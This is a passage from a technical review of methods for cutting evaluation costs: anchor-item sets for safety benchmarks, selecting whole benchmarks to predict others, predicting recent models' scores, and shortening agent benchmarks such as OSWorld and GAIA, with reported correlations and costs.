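The fixed sets were at most 0.05 behind adaptive testing, a small loss given that they let every model answer the same prompts. The comparison also slightly favours adaptive testing, because the set sizes were chosen by when it succeeds. Random items did as well as either approach on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench a random sample reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed. The version of Anchor Points tested here used only safe-or-unsafe scores.

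Safety scores are often close to the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. The IRT abilities of these 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, but spreading the scores over a wider scale doesn't add evidence that the models differ. For example, two models that score 99.8% and 99.9% on 1,000 items differ by only one response.

#### Failures that a small set misses

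An anchor set that ranks models well on average can still miss the failures that matter most. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's items lead a model to give a harmful response. The chance that 50 random items include none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. It takes about 300 random items to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if a model responds safely to all 50 items, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

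Small samples also make rankings less reliable. If model A fails 1% of the items and model B fails those items and another 2%, the two tie whenever the sample contains none of the extra items. This happens in 36% of 50-item samples.

Choosing items from the source models' results can help if new models fail on the same prompts as old ones, because those prompts separate the source models. But the safety study first discards items with a response variance of 0.01 or less. This removes only items on which all the source models behaved alike, since one exception among at most 82 models gives a variance of at least 0.012. If a new model is the first to fail on one of those prompts, the selected set will miss the failure, while a random sample might include the prompt.

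A small set is therefore suitable for comparing overall safety, but not for showing that a model has no rare failures. Averages can also hide differences between kinds of risk. According to the study, a model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

The columns of a response matrix can also be whole benchmarks, so that a team runs a few of them and predicts the scores on the rest. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, recommends an objective called facility location. It gives each benchmark a credit equal to its correlation with the most similar benchmark in the chosen set, counting negative correlations as zero, and looks for the set with the highest total:

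maximise Σⱼ max(i in chosen set) r(i, j)

This is almost the original anchor-point objective. Minimising the sum of 1 − r between items and their anchors is the same as maximising the sum of r, except that the two objectives handle negative correlations differently.

Suppose two chemistry tests correlate at 0.95, a law test and a history test correlate at 0.7, and all other pairs correlate at 0.3. Choosing both chemistry tests gives a total of 1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.6. Choosing one chemistry test and the law test gives 1 + 0.95 + 1 + 0.7 = 3.65.

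Smola chose benchmarks using some models and predicted the scores of other models. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than using each benchmark's average.

| Scores | Benchmarks run | Facility location | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 1 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
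| | 5 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 1 | 0.659 | 0.502 |
| | 5 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 5 | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 5 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

Only the MMLU gains and the gain from a single embedding task were statistically clear. In BenchPress, a collection of published scores, only a third of the matrix is filled, so too few models share benchmarks to estimate the correlations. No selection method was significantly better than chance on this collection.

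An earlier version of the paper recommended choosing benchmarks by their mutual information with the rest. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that the supporting comparison depended on how rounding errors had broken a tie. Mutual information favours benchmarks that the others predict well, but those benchmarks may predict the others poorly. This objection doesn't apply to mRMR, which uses mutual information to find items that are informative about the full score.

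Subject length matters as well, since MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. When the chosen subjects could contain at most 1% of all the questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 if it weighed each subject's benefit against its length, and 0.373 if it ignored length. Random choice reached 0.707.

#### Predicting the scores of recent models

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) used a larger version of the BenchPress data, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. Its predictor converts percentages to logits, then combines a model's general level, a benchmark's general level and a correction built from two factors.

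With a model's scores on five benchmarks known (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median prediction error over its published scores was 3.93 points. That figure is optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five on the same scores they used for testing and counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released before them. With five randomly chosen scores known for each new model, the median error was 4.83 points. With ten, it was 2.57, but the known scores again counted as having zero error. For a model with 21 published scores, that would make nearly half of the errors zero.

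Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked rankings on single benchmarks after hiding half of each model's scores. The predicted and remaining scores ordered 83.8% of model pairs correctly. The share rose to 88.0% for pairs at least 2 points apart and 92.1% for pairs at least 5 points apart. Predicted scores can therefore help rule out clearly weaker models, but ranking models with close scores still requires running the benchmark.

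The two papers disagree about whether careful selection helps on this kind of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that carefully chosen benchmarks clearly beat random ones at every budget, whereas Smola found no reliable gain. They used different versions of the data and different predictors, but part of the gap is probably because Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested on the same scores they used for selection. Smola tested on held-out models, which is closer to what a team faces with a new model.

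### Agent benchmarks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each can be expensive to run. Ling and colleagues found that clustered anchors had a small advantage on agent benchmarks with 2% of the items, but there is little other evidence. Other researchers have mostly tried different selection rules.

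*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that manages its tools, memory and retries, so the tests covered 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. The table shows Spearman correlations with the full ranking for five benchmarks, averaged over several ways of dividing the agents into old and new.

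| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Medium-difficulty tasks | Random tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced version) | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.903 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.808 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.780 |

The filter was no better than an average random draw on Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents (101), but it was much better on Online Mind2Web and CoreBench. Some of the agreement is automatic for both methods, because the kept tasks make up a third to a half of the full score. A single random draw can also be much worse than average, and the worst on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of 0.543.

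Score estimates were less reliable than rankings. When the test agents used a scaffold that none of the earlier agents had used, the best selection method for each benchmark gave an average R² of only 0.65 for scores, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for rankings.

Six benchmarks have both cost data and enough medium-difficulty tasks. Running one agent on all six typically costs about $720, and the filter would save about $450 of that if the kept tasks cost as much as the others. The filter needs full results from five to ten earlier agents, and closer to 15 for a stable choice of tasks. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks had medium difficulty. A big jump in agents' ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, so Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs to check the ranking.

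In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) shorten benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A full run of GPT-5.4 on one such benchmark costs about $4,000. They describe each task by how far each earlier agent got and whether that agent finished. They then look for a subset whose tasks are close to the benchmark as a whole but not too close to each other.

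To choose the set size, they leave out each agent in turn, select tasks using the other agents, and estimate the missing agent's score. They take the smallest size at which the estimates have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results, provided that sets with one task fewer and one task more also meet this threshold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks needed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
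| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 17% |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 18% |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 | 21% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 63 | 52 | 83% |

OSWorld 2.0 would benefit most from shortening, because its tasks take the longest. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 2 minutes per task on OSWorld and 21 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. But OSWorld 2.0 has only 63 tasks, so the method could remove just 11.

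A team can also save money without dropping tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task and predicts the outcome from its work so far. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) spends a fixed budget on test runs to find an agent cheap enough to use, rather than to reproduce the full ranking. It then checks whether the best affordable rival is measurably more accurate.
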